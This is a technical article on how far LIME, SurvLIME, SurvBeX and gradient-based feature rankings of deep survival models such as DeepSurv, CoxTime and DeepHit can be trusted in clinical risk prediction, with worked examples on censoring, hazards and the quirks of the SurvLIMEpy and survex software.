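# How far LIME and gradient feature rankings of deep survival models can be trusted in clinical risk prediction

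## Deep survival models and what a feature ranking claims

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death, a relapse or a diagnosis of dementia. A deep survival model is a neural network trained to predict, from a patient's current data, when the event will happen or how its risk builds up over time. These networks can pick up interactions between features that a statistician would otherwise have to specify by hand, but nobody can tell from the weights which features drive a prediction.

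Researchers respond by adding a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for the trained model's predictions without changing the model. LIME approximates the network near one patient with a simpler model, while gradient methods use the network's derivatives. Researchers often combine the explanations for many patients into a feature ranking, which orders the clinical features for the whole group. The possible meaning of this ranking depends on what the network outputs and how it was trained.

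### Patients whose event nobody saw

Suppose a hospital follows five patients from diagnosis and closes its study after 18 months.

| Patient | Months of follow-up | Last record | What the hospital knows about the time of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | died | 4 months |
| B | 6 | moved away | more than 6 months |
| C | 9 | died | 9 months |
| D | 14 | died | 14 months |
| E | 18 | alive at end of study | more than 18 months |

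Patients B and E in this table are right-censored, which means that follow-up ended before the event, so the hospital has only a lower bound on the time of the event. *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wiegrebe, Kopper and colleagues, 2023) also describes data where only an upper bound is known, or where the event happened between two visits, but the networks it reviews often handle little beyond right-censoring.

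If ordinary classification is used to predict death within a year, A and C are deaths, D and E are survivors, and B has no label. Counting B as a survivor gives a one-year mortality of 2 in 5, or 40%, which is too low if B died in month 8. Dropping B gives 2 in 4, or 50%, but ignores the fact that B survived for at least six months. Regression on the time of death underestimates survival. Treating the last contact as the death gives an average of 10.2 months, and dropping the censored patients gives 9, but the true average must exceed 10.2 because B and E both outlived their last contact. Arias Santa, Daza-Santacoloma and Serna Serna (2026), in *Predicting MCI-to-Alzheimer's Conversion*, give the same reason for using survival models to predict dementia.

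The standard remedy for a group is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Each time a death occurs, it takes the fraction of patients still being followed who survive, and it multiplies these fractions together. Four of the five patients survive month 4. B then leaves, so B counts in the first fraction but not the second. Two of the remaining three patients survive month 9. The estimated one-year survival is 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%, so the estimated mortality is about 47%.

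This works only if patients who leave have the same prospects as similar patients who stay. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, point out that marginalised groups often have more censoring, which can make their predicted survival too high. Explanation methods can't correct this error because they only explain what the network learned.

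### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

Write T for the time of the event. The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that a patient is still free of the event at time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which events occur at time t among patients who have got that far:

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

With a hazard of 0.05 per month, about 5 in 100 of the patients alive at the start of a month die during it. The cumulative hazard H(t) adds up the hazard from time 0 to t, that is, H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du. A patient gets through a short interval of length Δ with probability close to 1 − h(t)Δ, and multiplying these probabilities over all the intervals up to t gives, in the limit,

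S(t) = exp(−H(t)), or equally H(t) = −log S(t).

A constant hazard of 0.05 per month gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.6 after a year and a survival probability of 0.55. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

### Three networks and their outputs

DeepSurv, which Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2018), in *DeepSurv*, introduced, outputs a single number for each patient: the log-risk score g(x), where x stands for the patient's features. It keeps the form of the Cox model, the usual regression for survival data, in which

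h(t|x) = h₀(t) · exp(g(x)).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is common to all patients and carries all the dependence on time. In the Cox model g is a weighted sum of the features; in DeepSurv it is a neural network. Either way, the ratio of two patients' hazards is exp(g(x₁) − g(x₂)) at every moment, which is the proportional hazards assumption. Adding up the hazard over time gives the survival curve

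S(t|x) = exp(−H₀(t) · exp(g(x))),

where H₀(t) is the cumulative baseline hazard.

If two patients have scores of 0 and 0.69, the second has twice the hazard of the first throughout. Early on, when H₀ = 0.02, their survival probabilities are 0.98 and 0.96. When H₀ reaches 0.2 they are 0.82 and 0.67, and when it reaches 2 they are 0.14 and 0.02. Although the scores stay fixed, the gap in survival widens from 2 percentage points to 15 and then narrows to 12. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, note that an attribution (the number an explanation gives to one feature for one patient) therefore generally varies with time on the survival scale, even if the model has proportional hazards. A ranking therefore needs to be labelled with the output it explains and, if that output is a probability, the time horizon.

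DeepSurv learns g by maximising the Cox partial likelihood. For each observed death, this asks how probable it was that this patient died, out of everyone still under observation and alive just before:

L = ∏ exp(g(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(g(xⱼ)),

with the product over observed deaths i and the sum over the patients j still at risk at that moment. For the five patients above it has three factors. All five appear in the denominator for A's death, C, D and E in the one for C's death, and D and E in the one for D's. B contributes to the first denominator only, and E to all three, although neither has an observed death.

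Adding a constant c to every patient's score multiplies each numerator and each denominator by exp(c), so L stays the same. The partial likelihood therefore determines g only up to a constant. The survival curve does not change either, because the usual (Breslow) estimate of H₀ adds 1/Σⱼ exp(g(xⱼ)) at each death, and the constant divides that by exp(c), which cancels the extra factor in the patient's own exp(g(x)). Since only differences between patients' scores have meaning, an explanation of g has to account for a difference or a slope, not for the level of a single score such as 1.3.

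CoxTime, introduced by Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019) in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*, drops the proportional hazards assumption by feeding time into the network as another input, so the hazard becomes h₀(t) · exp(g(t, x)). Unlike DeepSurv, it can represent an operation that raises the risk of death in the first weeks and lowers it afterwards. Its score is also less constrained than DeepSurv's. Adding any function of time b(t) to g leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the likelihood only compares patients at the same time. Two patients' scores can therefore be compared at month 3, but one patient's score at month 3 can't be compared with their score at month 12.

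*DeepHit* (Lee, Zame and colleagues) divides time into months and trains a network to output a probability of death for each month, with a final layer that makes the probabilities sum to one. If there are several causes of death, the network outputs a probability for each month and cause. It has no log-risk score or baseline hazard. Survival to a given month is one minus the total probability of death up to that month. If the monthly probabilities add up to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 over the first three half-years, then S at 18 months is 0.55. For a patient who died, the loss rewards a high probability in the month of death; for patient B, it rewards a high probability of living past month 6. A further term penalises the network for giving a patient who died by some date a lower predicted risk by that date than a patient who outlived it.

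### How well the network predicts

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient whose event came first. A pair is comparable if the earlier of the two times is an observed event. Seven of the ten pairs in the table are comparable; the other three pair B with C, D and E, and nobody knows whether B died before them. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1. The Brier score at a horizon is the average squared difference between the predicted survival probability and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death), with extra weight on patients of known status to make up for the censored ones. A lower Brier score is better. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event.

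These measures can disagree, as Kvamme and colleagues' comparison shows on SUPPORT (8,873 patients) and METABRIC (1,904 patients with breast cancer). The Brier scores are averages over the follow-up period.

| Model | SUPPORT: C-index | SUPPORT: Brier | METABRIC: C-index | METABRIC: Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Cox | 0.598 | 0.217 | 0.628 | 0.183 |
| DeepSurv (their version) | 0.611 | 0.214 | 0.636 | 0.176 |
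| CoxTime | 0.629 | 0.212 | 0.662 | 0.172 |
| DeepHit | 0.642 | 0.223 | 0.675 | 0.184 |

DeepHit orders patients best but gives the worst probability estimates. Kvamme and colleagues attribute this to choosing DeepHit's settings by C-index, which pushed its loss towards ordering and away from likelihood. An explanation of DeepHit's one-year survival probability could therefore be perfectly accurate about the network even if the probability itself is wrong.

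A good C-index also does not show which features produced it. In the Alzheimer's benchmark by Arias Santa and colleagues, seven quite different models, including DeepSurv and DeepHit, scored between 0.853 and 0.863 on 661 patients. On an external cohort, DeepSurv fell to 0.551, hardly better than guessing, while a simple parametric model still scored 0.760. The size of the drop is uncertain because that cohort had only 78 patients, but a feature ranking from the original data would not have indicated it.

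### From one patient to a group

LIME and gradient methods are local, meaning they produce a set of attributions for one patient. A ranking describes a group, so researchers have to choose how to combine the attributions of individual patients. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival*, a study of patients receiving palliative radiotherapy for bone metastases, is a typical case. It applied a survival version of LIME to a DeepSurv model, once for each held-out patient, and reported the median attribution for each feature. Positive values indicate higher predicted one-year mortality. Poor performance status (a clinician's grading of how well a patient manages daily life) ranked first at +0.472, with the middle half of patients between +0.320 and +0.598, followed by planned radiation dose at −0.168, high-risk primary tumour type at +0.138 and liver metastases at +0.116.

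### Three claims

A clinician may take "planned dose ranks second" as a claim about reliance (this network's output depends on the planned dose), information (in the data, the dose helps predict who dies) or causation (a different dose would change the patient's outcome).

An invented network for patients with lung disease shows how these come apart. Its score is

g(x) = 0.8 · (home oxygen) + 0.5 · (weight in kilograms) − 0.5 · (weight in pounds),

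with both weights on a standardised scale, and in this hospital body weight has nothing to do with survival. The two weight terms cancel for every real patient. Still, an explanation that moves one weight column and holds the other finds an effect of 0.5, and it is right, because that is what the network computes. So the network relies on weight in kilograms, and weight carries no information. Training need not remove the pair, either: the partial likelihood depends only on the sum of the two coefficients, and only a penalty on large weights, which DeepSurv's loss does include, pushes them towards zero. Home oxygen does carry information, since doctors prescribe it to patients whose lungs are failing. Taking the oxygen away would not make anyone live longer.

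*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation in a proof. A model predicts a target that is pure noise from the difference between two identical features, with an expected squared error of 1. Shuffling one of the features raises the error to 3, so even a method that measures importance by lost accuracy assigns importance to a feature that predicts nothing.

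A feature can also carry information about risk without the model relying on it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 Americans with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. One method of dividing the prediction among the features gave body mass index no credit. Another, which accounts for correlations in the data, gave it some. Both results are correct because the first method measures how much the model relies on a feature, while the second reflects the information the feature carries.

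*Predicting cardiovascular risk from national administrative databases* reports a similar result for a deep survival model in New Zealand. Without the ready-made predictors for diabetes and for earlier hospital stays with atrial fibrillation, the network attached more risk to the diagnosis codes for the same conditions. The share of variation it explained fell only slightly, from 0.468 to 0.461 in women and from 0.383 to 0.379 in men. The data contained the same information in two forms, and how much the network relied on the diagnosis codes depended on whether the ready-made predictors were also included.

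"Information" can mean two things here. Ewald and colleagues distinguish a biomarker that predicts the disease on its own from one that still adds to the prediction once the doctor has all the other measurements, and no single importance score can measure both. A feature can have a causal effect and still add nothing in the second sense. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the example of a cause that acts entirely through an intermediate variable. If a drug prolongs life only by lowering blood pressure, and the network already receives the resulting blood pressure as an input, the dose adds nothing to the prediction, though changing the dose would change the outcome.

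LIME and gradients can at best support the reliance claim. Both work from the network's response to its inputs, and neither checks an attribution against the patient's actual outcome. Raskutti and colleagues point out that the result of integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method, depends on the network, the patient and the reference patient used for comparison, not on how features and outcomes are associated in the population. Applied papers regularly claim more than this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists published examples, such as the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions.

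For the radiotherapy patients, the −0.168 is evidence that the network predicts lower mortality at higher planned doses, but not that a higher dose prolongs life, since doctors may well plan larger doses for the patients they expect to live.

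## How LIME explains one patient's predicted survival

The radiotherapy study's −0.168 for planned dose is derived from one number per patient. Each number came from a small, readable model that approximated the network's predictions for inputs close to that patient's. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the usual method for building such a model, called a surrogate. It works with any network because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

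Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined the explanation for a patient x as the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, q, πₓ) + Ω(q), over all q in a family of simple models.

Here f is the model to explain and q is a candidate surrogate, such as a linear model. The function πₓ(z) gives an artificial patient z less weight the further z is from x. L measures how badly q imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated q is. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues used

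L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − q(z))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width.

### Perturb, predict, weight, fit

LIME first perturbs the patient's features to create neighbours, typically hundreds or thousands. It runs the network on each neighbour, weights each by its closeness to the patient, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs by weighted least squares. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most K non-zero coefficients. They chose the K features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and refitted the linear model on those features alone.

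"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used texts and images as examples. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it had relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. LIME creates neighbours of a post by deleting some of its words. A blood pressure can't be deleted in the same way, so with clinical data the software has to generate new values.

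If the network's output bends sharply even close to the patient, no linear surrogate will be faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the surrogate's error on the neighbours and showing it to the user.

### Explaining a single number

LIME needs a model that returns one number, but a survival network predicts a curve. The simplest solution is to explain one number from the curve, such as the one-year risk, 1 − S(12). Langbein and colleagues warn that reducing the curve to one number loses a lot of information.

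Suppose a network has learned that the hazard is 0.02 per month without an operation, and that the operation triples it for three months and halves it from then on.

| Horizon | H without operation | H with operation | Risk without | Risk with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.06 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| 15 months | 0.30 | 0.30 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 60 months | 1.20 | 0.75 | 69.9% | 52.8% |

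If LIME explains the 15-month risk, it gives the operation an attribution of zero. Separate runs at the three horizons would show a harmful effect, no effect and a protective effect, so a few extra runs recover most of what a single run misses.

In DeepSurv, unlike in CoxTime and DeepHit, predicted survival curves differ between patients only through a single number, the log-risk score g. Applying LIME to g therefore loses none of the patient-specific information in the curve.

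### SurvLIME: a Cox model as the surrogate

Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, replaced the linear surrogate with a Cox model, which can imitate a whole curve. Its cumulative hazard for a neighbour z is

H_Cox(t|z) = H₀(t) · exp(β·z),

where β·z is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. The task is to find the β that brings these curves closest to the network's curves.

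The Nelson–Aalen estimator computes the baseline H₀ from the training data. It starts at zero and, at each death, adds one divided by the number of patients still at risk. For the hospital's five patients, it adds 1/5 at month 4, 1/3 at month 9 and 1/2 at month 14, giving running totals of 0.20, 0.53 and 1.03. Langbein and colleagues note that the existing software uses the Breslow estimator instead. Without features, every exp(g) in the Breslow denominator equals 1, so the two estimators agree except in how they handle tied deaths.

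SurvLIME then creates a set of neighbours z₁, z₂ and so on, including the patient, and uses the network to predict the cumulative hazard of each. These curves are step functions. Hⱼ(zₖ) is the value of neighbour k's curve in time interval j, H₀ⱼ is the baseline in that interval, and Δtⱼ is the interval's length.

On the original scale, β sits inside an exponential, which makes the fitting problem hard. Taking logarithms turns the surrogate into ln H₀ⱼ + β·zₖ. The gap between the network and the surrogate is then

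rₖⱼ − β·zₖ, where rₖⱼ = ln Hⱼ(zₖ) − ln H₀ⱼ.

So rₖⱼ is the log of the ratio between the neighbour's predicted cumulative hazard and the group's. Squaring the gap, multiplying it by the interval's length and adding up the intervals gives the squared distance between the two log curves. With a closeness weight wₖ for each neighbour, the problem is to minimise

Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ Δtⱼ · (rₖⱼ − β·zₖ)².

This objective is a sum of squares of linear functions of β, so it is convex, and any minimum a solver finds is a global minimum. *SurvLIMEpy* (Pachón-García, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues, 2023), a Python implementation, passes it to a convex solver. The R package survex instead uses a general-purpose search that starts from zero and ignores the user's iteration limit (*R/surv_lime.R*, 2023 source file). R's default limit for this search is 500 iterations, which may be too few for a model with many features.

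Since β·zₖ is the same in every interval, the solution depends on the rₖⱼ only through their average over time, r̄ₖ. SurvLIME in this form is a weighted linear regression of r̄ₖ on the features, without an intercept. For DeepSurv, r̄ₖ is g(zₖ) plus a constant, so SurvLIME is almost the same as LIME applied to the log-risk score.

### An example with two features

This example uses a network with two features, age and tumour size, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The patient's age is 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the tumour size is 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. There are two equally long time intervals, with baseline values of 0.10 and 0.15.

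| | Age | Tumour size | Weight | H, interval 1 | H, interval 2 | Log ratio r̄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patient | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.426 | 0.639 | 1.45 |
| Older neighbour | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.863 | 1.75 |
| Younger neighbour | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.474 | 1.15 |
| Larger tumour | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.821 | 1.70 |
| Smaller tumour | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.332 | 0.498 | 1.20 |

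The older and younger neighbours differ by 1 in age and 0.60 in log ratio. The larger-tumour and smaller-tumour neighbours differ by 1 in tumour size and 0.50 in log ratio. Coefficients of 0.60 for age and 0.50 for tumour size fit every row exactly (for the patient, 0.60 × 2.0 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 1.45), so they are the solution, and LIME ranks age above tumour size.

Now suppose the network predicts a cumulative hazard about 39% lower for everyone, so that each log ratio falls by 0.5, but responds to age and tumour size exactly as before. The surrogate has no intercept to absorb the 0.5, so its coefficients change instead. The best fit becomes 0.37 for age and 0.44 for tumour size, which ranks tumour size above age. The coefficient for age falls more because each coefficient shifts in proportion to the patient's value of that feature.

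Such a mismatch is likely in practice because high-risk patients contribute many of the deaths in a mixed group, so the group's Nelson–Aalen curve usually lies above the predicted curve of a patient with average features. An intercept would restore 0.60 and 0.50 in the example, but neither the formula in Pachón-García and colleagues nor the survex code has one. Users of SurvLIMEpy can supply their own baseline, but this helps only if that baseline removes the constant.

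### When the coefficients give the order

Pachón-García and colleagues rank features by the size of the coefficient, |βᵢ|, if all features are standardised. Otherwise they rank them by |βᵢxᵢ|, the size of the coefficient times the patient's value. This product doesn't depend on the feature's units. For example, measuring age in decades instead of years makes the coefficient ten times larger and the patient's value ten times smaller. The survex code fits its surrogate in the units of the data it receives, so its coefficients need this multiplication unless the user standardised the data first.

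The rule based on |βᵢ| measures how much the prediction would change if the feature changed, while the rule based on |βᵢxᵢ| measures how much the feature's current value contributes to the score. A patient of average age has a standardised age of 0, so age contributes nothing to that patient's score, however large its coefficient.

Multiplying a coefficient by the feature's value also gives a result that depends on where the feature's scale puts zero. Suppose the log hazard rises by 0.5 for each degree Celsius of body temperature. At 37 °C the product is 18.5. For the same patient and network in Fahrenheit, the coefficient is 0.28, the temperature is 98.6 and the product is 27.4. Standardising avoids this by fixing zero at the group's average.

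### One coefficient for all times

The Cox surrogate assumes proportional hazards near the patient, even if the network does not. It gives each feature one coefficient for the whole follow-up period, so SurvLIME cannot show an effect that changes direction over time.

In the operation example, if the baseline is the curve without the operation, the coefficient is the average log ratio over follow-up. It is +0.62 with 12 months of follow-up, which makes the operation look harmful, and −0.11 with 60 months, which makes it look mildly protective. With about 44 months of follow-up, the early and late effects cancel and the coefficient is zero, even though the operation changes the predicted hazard at every moment.

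Neural networks and other flexible models can learn effects that change over time. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with a treatment that helped at first and did harm later. A survival forest (an ensemble of decision trees) learned this reversal, which they showed by plotting each patient's predicted survival curve with and without treatment. SurvLIME would have to reduce the difference between the two curves to one number. For a network that doesn't assume proportional hazards, applying LIME at several time horizons is more informative.

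### Neighbours who could not exist

The surrogate is fitted only to the neighbours, so the explanation depends on how the software generates them. Kovalev and colleagues drew neighbours uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around the patient and gave them weights that fall to zero at the edge. Langbein and colleagues criticise them for neither justifying this weighting kernel nor comparing it with others.

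SurvLIMEpy draws every feature from a normal distribution centred on the patient's value. The standard deviation is a fraction of the feature's standard deviation in the training data. With n training patients and p features, the default fraction is

[4 / (n(p + 2))]^(1/(p + 4)),

or about 0.70 for 1,000 patients and 20 features. The weights come from the same normal density, which narrows the effective neighbourhood to about 0.49 standard deviations. The survex code draws from the full standard deviation and weights more gently. For 20 continuous features this works out at about 0.96, roughly twice as wide, and the width can affect the ranking.

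This method handles binary features badly because SurvLIMEpy treats a 0/1 column as continuous. If 30% of patients have liver metastases, the column has a standard deviation of 0.46, and neighbours of a patient without metastases get values spread around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Half of these values are negative, which is impossible for a real patient. The network still returns a prediction for a value such as −0.3, but nothing in its training determined what that prediction should be.

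The survex code avoids this for features that the user has declared categorical by drawing their values from the frequencies in the training data, so every drawn value is one that can occur. But the draw doesn't depend on the patient's own category, and with 20 features a neighbour in a different category loses only about 4% of its weight, so the explanation is hardly local for these features. Numeric 0/1 columns that the user hasn't declared categorical are still drawn from the normal distribution.

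Both packages draw each feature independently, which breaks the correlations between features. In a dataset that Pachón-García and colleagues used from a chronic liver disease trial, bilirubin has a correlation of 0.69 with a risk score that doctors calculate partly from bilirubin. Independent sampling creates neighbours with higher bilirubin but a lower score than the patient. In the invented lung network, it would give almost every neighbour a weight in kilograms that doesn't match its weight in pounds. The surrogate may describe the network's behaviour on such inputs well, even though no patient will ever have them.

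### The weight that grows without limit

The published SurvLIME objective also multiplies each squared gap between the log curves by v², where v = H/ln(H) and H is the network's prediction for that neighbour and interval. Kovalev and colleagues used this weight to try to correct for the difference between a gap in the log curves and a gap in the curves themselves. But ln(1) = 0, so the weight grows without limit as H approaches 1, which is where predicted survival passes 37%. Their condition that H must stay above a small positive number prevents the logarithm of zero but doesn't limit the weight near H = 1.

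| H | Survival | v² in the original formula | v² in survex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.000005 | 10,100 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.002 | 133 |
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.52 | 13.7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 9,700 | 8.4 |
| 2.00 | 14% | 8.3 | 7.5 |

For a high-risk patient, the explanation can therefore depend almost entirely on the few neighbours and intervals where H is near 1. Even in the two-feature example, where H never exceeds 0.87, the older neighbour's second interval counts over 450 times as much as the younger neighbour's first, per unit of time and closeness weight.

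The division by ln(H) seems unnecessary. When two curves are close, H − H_Cox is approximately H · (ln H − ln H_Cox), so multiplying a gap in logs by H approximates the gap in cumulative hazard, and the factor H has no singularity.

Pachón-García and colleagues keep the original formula. The survex code adds 1.0001 to both H and H₀ before taking logarithms. The package's documentation, ModelOriented's *Helper functions for predict_parts.R*, says this is to keep the weights from being negative, but the objective squares the weights, so their sign doesn't matter. The addition moves the problem from H = 1 to H = 0, as the last column shows, so the start of follow-up, when hardly anyone has died, now dominates the fit.

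The addition also changes what the coefficients mean. If a neighbour's cumulative hazard is 0.20 and the baseline is 0.10, the log ratio is 0.69. After the addition, it is ln(1.2001/1.1001), or 0.087. The result is no longer a log hazard ratio, yet *R/surv_lime.R* uses it in the ordinary Cox formula to draw the surrogate's survival curve. The order of the features may stay the same, but the sizes of the coefficients are not comparable with those from SurvLIMEpy or a Cox model.

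### Changing the distance or the surrogate

SurvLIME-Inf, which Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME-Inf*, introduced, keeps the Cox surrogate and changes the distance. Instead of adding up squared gaps over time, it takes the largest gap for each neighbour:

minimise Σₖ wₖ · maxⱼ |rₖⱼ − β·zₖ|.

Since β·zₖ does not change over time, only the largest and smallest log ratios of each neighbour matter. The problem therefore becomes a linear programme with two constraints per neighbour. It does not use the factor H/ln(H), so it avoids that factor's singularity.

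The drawback of SurvLIME-Inf is its sensitivity to extremes. In the operation example with 60 months of follow-up, the log ratio starts at 1.10 and ends at −0.47. SurvLIME-Inf puts the coefficient halfway between them, at +0.31, while SurvLIME's time average was −0.11. The two methods therefore give opposite signs for the operation's effect, and neither can show that the operation raises risk at first and lowers it later. In the simulations by Utkin and colleagues, SurvLIME-Inf came closer to the coefficients of the model it explained when that model had 10 or 20 training patients, and SurvLIME came closer with 30 or 40. Speed is also a weak reason to choose SurvLIME-Inf, since Pachón-García and colleagues found the gain negligible in their implementation.

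SurvBeX, from Utkin, Eremenko and Konstantinov (2023), in *SurvBeX*, replaces the Cox model with the Beran estimator. This is a Kaplan–Meier curve in which training patients who resemble the patient count for more. SurvBeX gives training patient i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ bⱼ²(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² / τ),

where xⱼ and xᵢⱼ are the two patients' values of feature j and τ sets how quickly the weight falls. A large bⱼ means that a difference in feature j quickly makes a training patient irrelevant. SurvBeX searches for the b that makes these curves match the network's curves for all the neighbours.

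The surrogate's survival curves can now cross, so SurvBeX doesn't assume proportional hazards or a linear effect on the log hazard. Utkin and colleagues tested SurvBeX and SurvLIME on a survival forest trained on two groups of patients whose risk depended on different features. SurvBeX put 96% of feature pairs in the right order, compared with 69% for SurvLIME. SurvLIME did better when the model being explained was a Cox model. SurvBeX's optimisation is also harder and slower, and the method needs the training data every time it explains a patient.

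SurvBeX also loses the direction of each feature's effect, which SurvLIME provides. Its formula contains only the square of bⱼ, so the sign of bⱼ carries no information. SurvBeX can fit the operation's two crossing curves and give the operation a high importance, but a clinician can't tell from that importance whether the operation raises or lowers the predicted risk, or when.

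## How gradients explain one patient's predicted survival

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the network's output would change if that feature rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. The gradient keeps the sign that SurvBeX loses, and it needs no neighbours or surrogate. Neural-network software computes it with the same procedure it uses during training to find how the loss depends on each weight. Unlike LIME, this procedure needs access to the inside of the network.

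A survival network predicts a curve, so *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein and colleagues) applies each gradient method separately at every time point. Each feature then has a curve of attributions instead of a single number. In the formulas below, f(t|x) is the output to explain at time t, usually the survival probability S(t|x).

### Methods that measure sensitivity

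The plain gradient, Grad(t), gives feature j the attribution

∂f(t|x)/∂xⱼ.

If the slope of predicted one-year survival with respect to age is −0.02 per year, the network would predict survival about 2 percentage points lower for an otherwise identical patient one year older. The slope does not show how much the patient's actual age contributes to the prediction. For a 0/1 feature such as liver metastases, the slope at 0 can differ from the change in the prediction between 0 and 1.

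Slopes can be erratic. Many networks consist of units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so a tiny change in a blood value can make the slope jump. SmoothGrad, or SG(t), therefore averages the slope over noisy copies of the patient:

E[∂f(t|x + ε)/∂xⱼ], with ε drawn from a normal distribution around zero.

By default, the software in Koenen and Langbein's *Gradient-Based Feature Attribution for Survival Neural Networks* uses 10 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.1, meaning a standard deviation of one tenth of the feature's range.

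SmoothGrad is closely related to LIME. Suppose LIME explains a single number, draws each feature independently from a normal distribution centred on the patient's value, weights the neighbours with a normal kernel and fits an intercept. As the number of neighbours grows, LIME's coefficients approach the average slopes that SmoothGrad computes with noise of the matching width. As that width shrinks to zero, these average slopes approach the plain gradient.

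### Methods that divide a prediction into parts

Gradient times input, G×I(t), multiplies each slope by the patient's value:

xⱼ · ∂f(t|x)/∂xⱼ.

Multiplying each gradient by its feature value treats the output as changing linearly between the patient and a patient whose features are all zero, so the products add up to roughly f(t|x) − f(t|0). Langbein and colleagues give f(t|x) as the target for this sum, which is right only if the output is zero when all features are zero. That is not generally true of a survival probability.

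Integrated gradients, IntGrad(t), makes the comparison explicit by choosing a reference patient x̃. The method moves from x̃ to x in a straight line, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two patients:

(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(t|x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xⱼ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the reference patient to 1 at the patient being explained. Adding up the slopes along this path gives the total change in the output, so the attributions sum exactly to f(t|x) − f(t|x̃), even when the output is curved. Software replaces the integral with an average over a few points (10 by default in Koenen and Langbein's package), so the computed sum is approximate.

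### The gradient of a DeepSurv survival curve

DeepSurv's cumulative hazard is H(t|x) = H₀(t) · exp(g(x)), and its survival function is S(t|x) = exp(−H(t|x)). Differentiating the first gives

∂H(t|x)/∂xⱼ = H(t|x) · ∂g(x)/∂xⱼ,

and differentiating the second gives −S(t|x) times that slope, so

∂S(t|x)/∂xⱼ = −H(t|x) · S(t|x) · ∂g(x)/∂xⱼ.

Only the last factor depends on the feature, and it does not depend on time. If age has twice the slope of tumour size at three months, it also has twice the slope at five years. So one patient's features rank in the same order at every time, and no feature's slope can change sign over time. The same is true of gradient times input, because the patient's values don't change with time either.

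The size of the slopes changes during follow-up through the factor H · S = H · exp(−H). Its derivative with respect to H is (1 − H) · exp(−H), so the factor rises until H = 1 and then falls. At the peak, S and the factor both equal exp(−1), or about 0.37. A feature with a slope of 0.5 on the log-risk scale therefore has a slope no steeper than about −0.18 on the survival scale. At the start of follow-up nearly every patient is alive whatever their features, and at the end hardly anyone is, so the slopes are close to zero in both periods.

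A high-risk patient reaches H = 1 sooner than a low-risk one. The rise and fall of a Grad(t) curve reflects where the patient is on the survival curve, and a clinician shouldn't read it as a feature becoming more and then less important to the disease. On the cumulative hazard scale, the slopes are scaled only by H, so they keep growing over time. On the log-risk scale, they are constant.

### One patient, three orders

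Suppose a DeepSurv network has learned

g(x) = 0.6 · (age) + 0.4 · (tumour size) + tanh(blood marker),

where all features are standardised and tanh is an S-shaped function that is steep near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The patient has an age of 0.5, a tumour size of 2 and a marker of 2. The reference patient is average, with zero for every feature. At a horizon where H₀ = 0.2, the network predicts a survival of 20.7% for the patient and 81.9% for the reference patient.

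| Feature | Patient's value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.5 | −0.196 | −0.098 | −0.094 |
| Tumour size | 2.0 | −0.130 | −0.261 | −0.250 |
| Blood marker | 2.0 | −0.023 | −0.046 | −0.268 |

Age ranks first by gradient, tumour size by gradient times input, and the blood marker by integrated gradients. All three results are correct. A small rise in age would lower this patient's predicted survival more than an equally small rise in any other feature. But the patient is only slightly older than average, so age accounts for little of the difference in predicted survival from the reference patient. The marker's rise from 0 to 2 accounts for more of that difference than any other feature does, but its effect has levelled off, so a further rise would hardly change the prediction.

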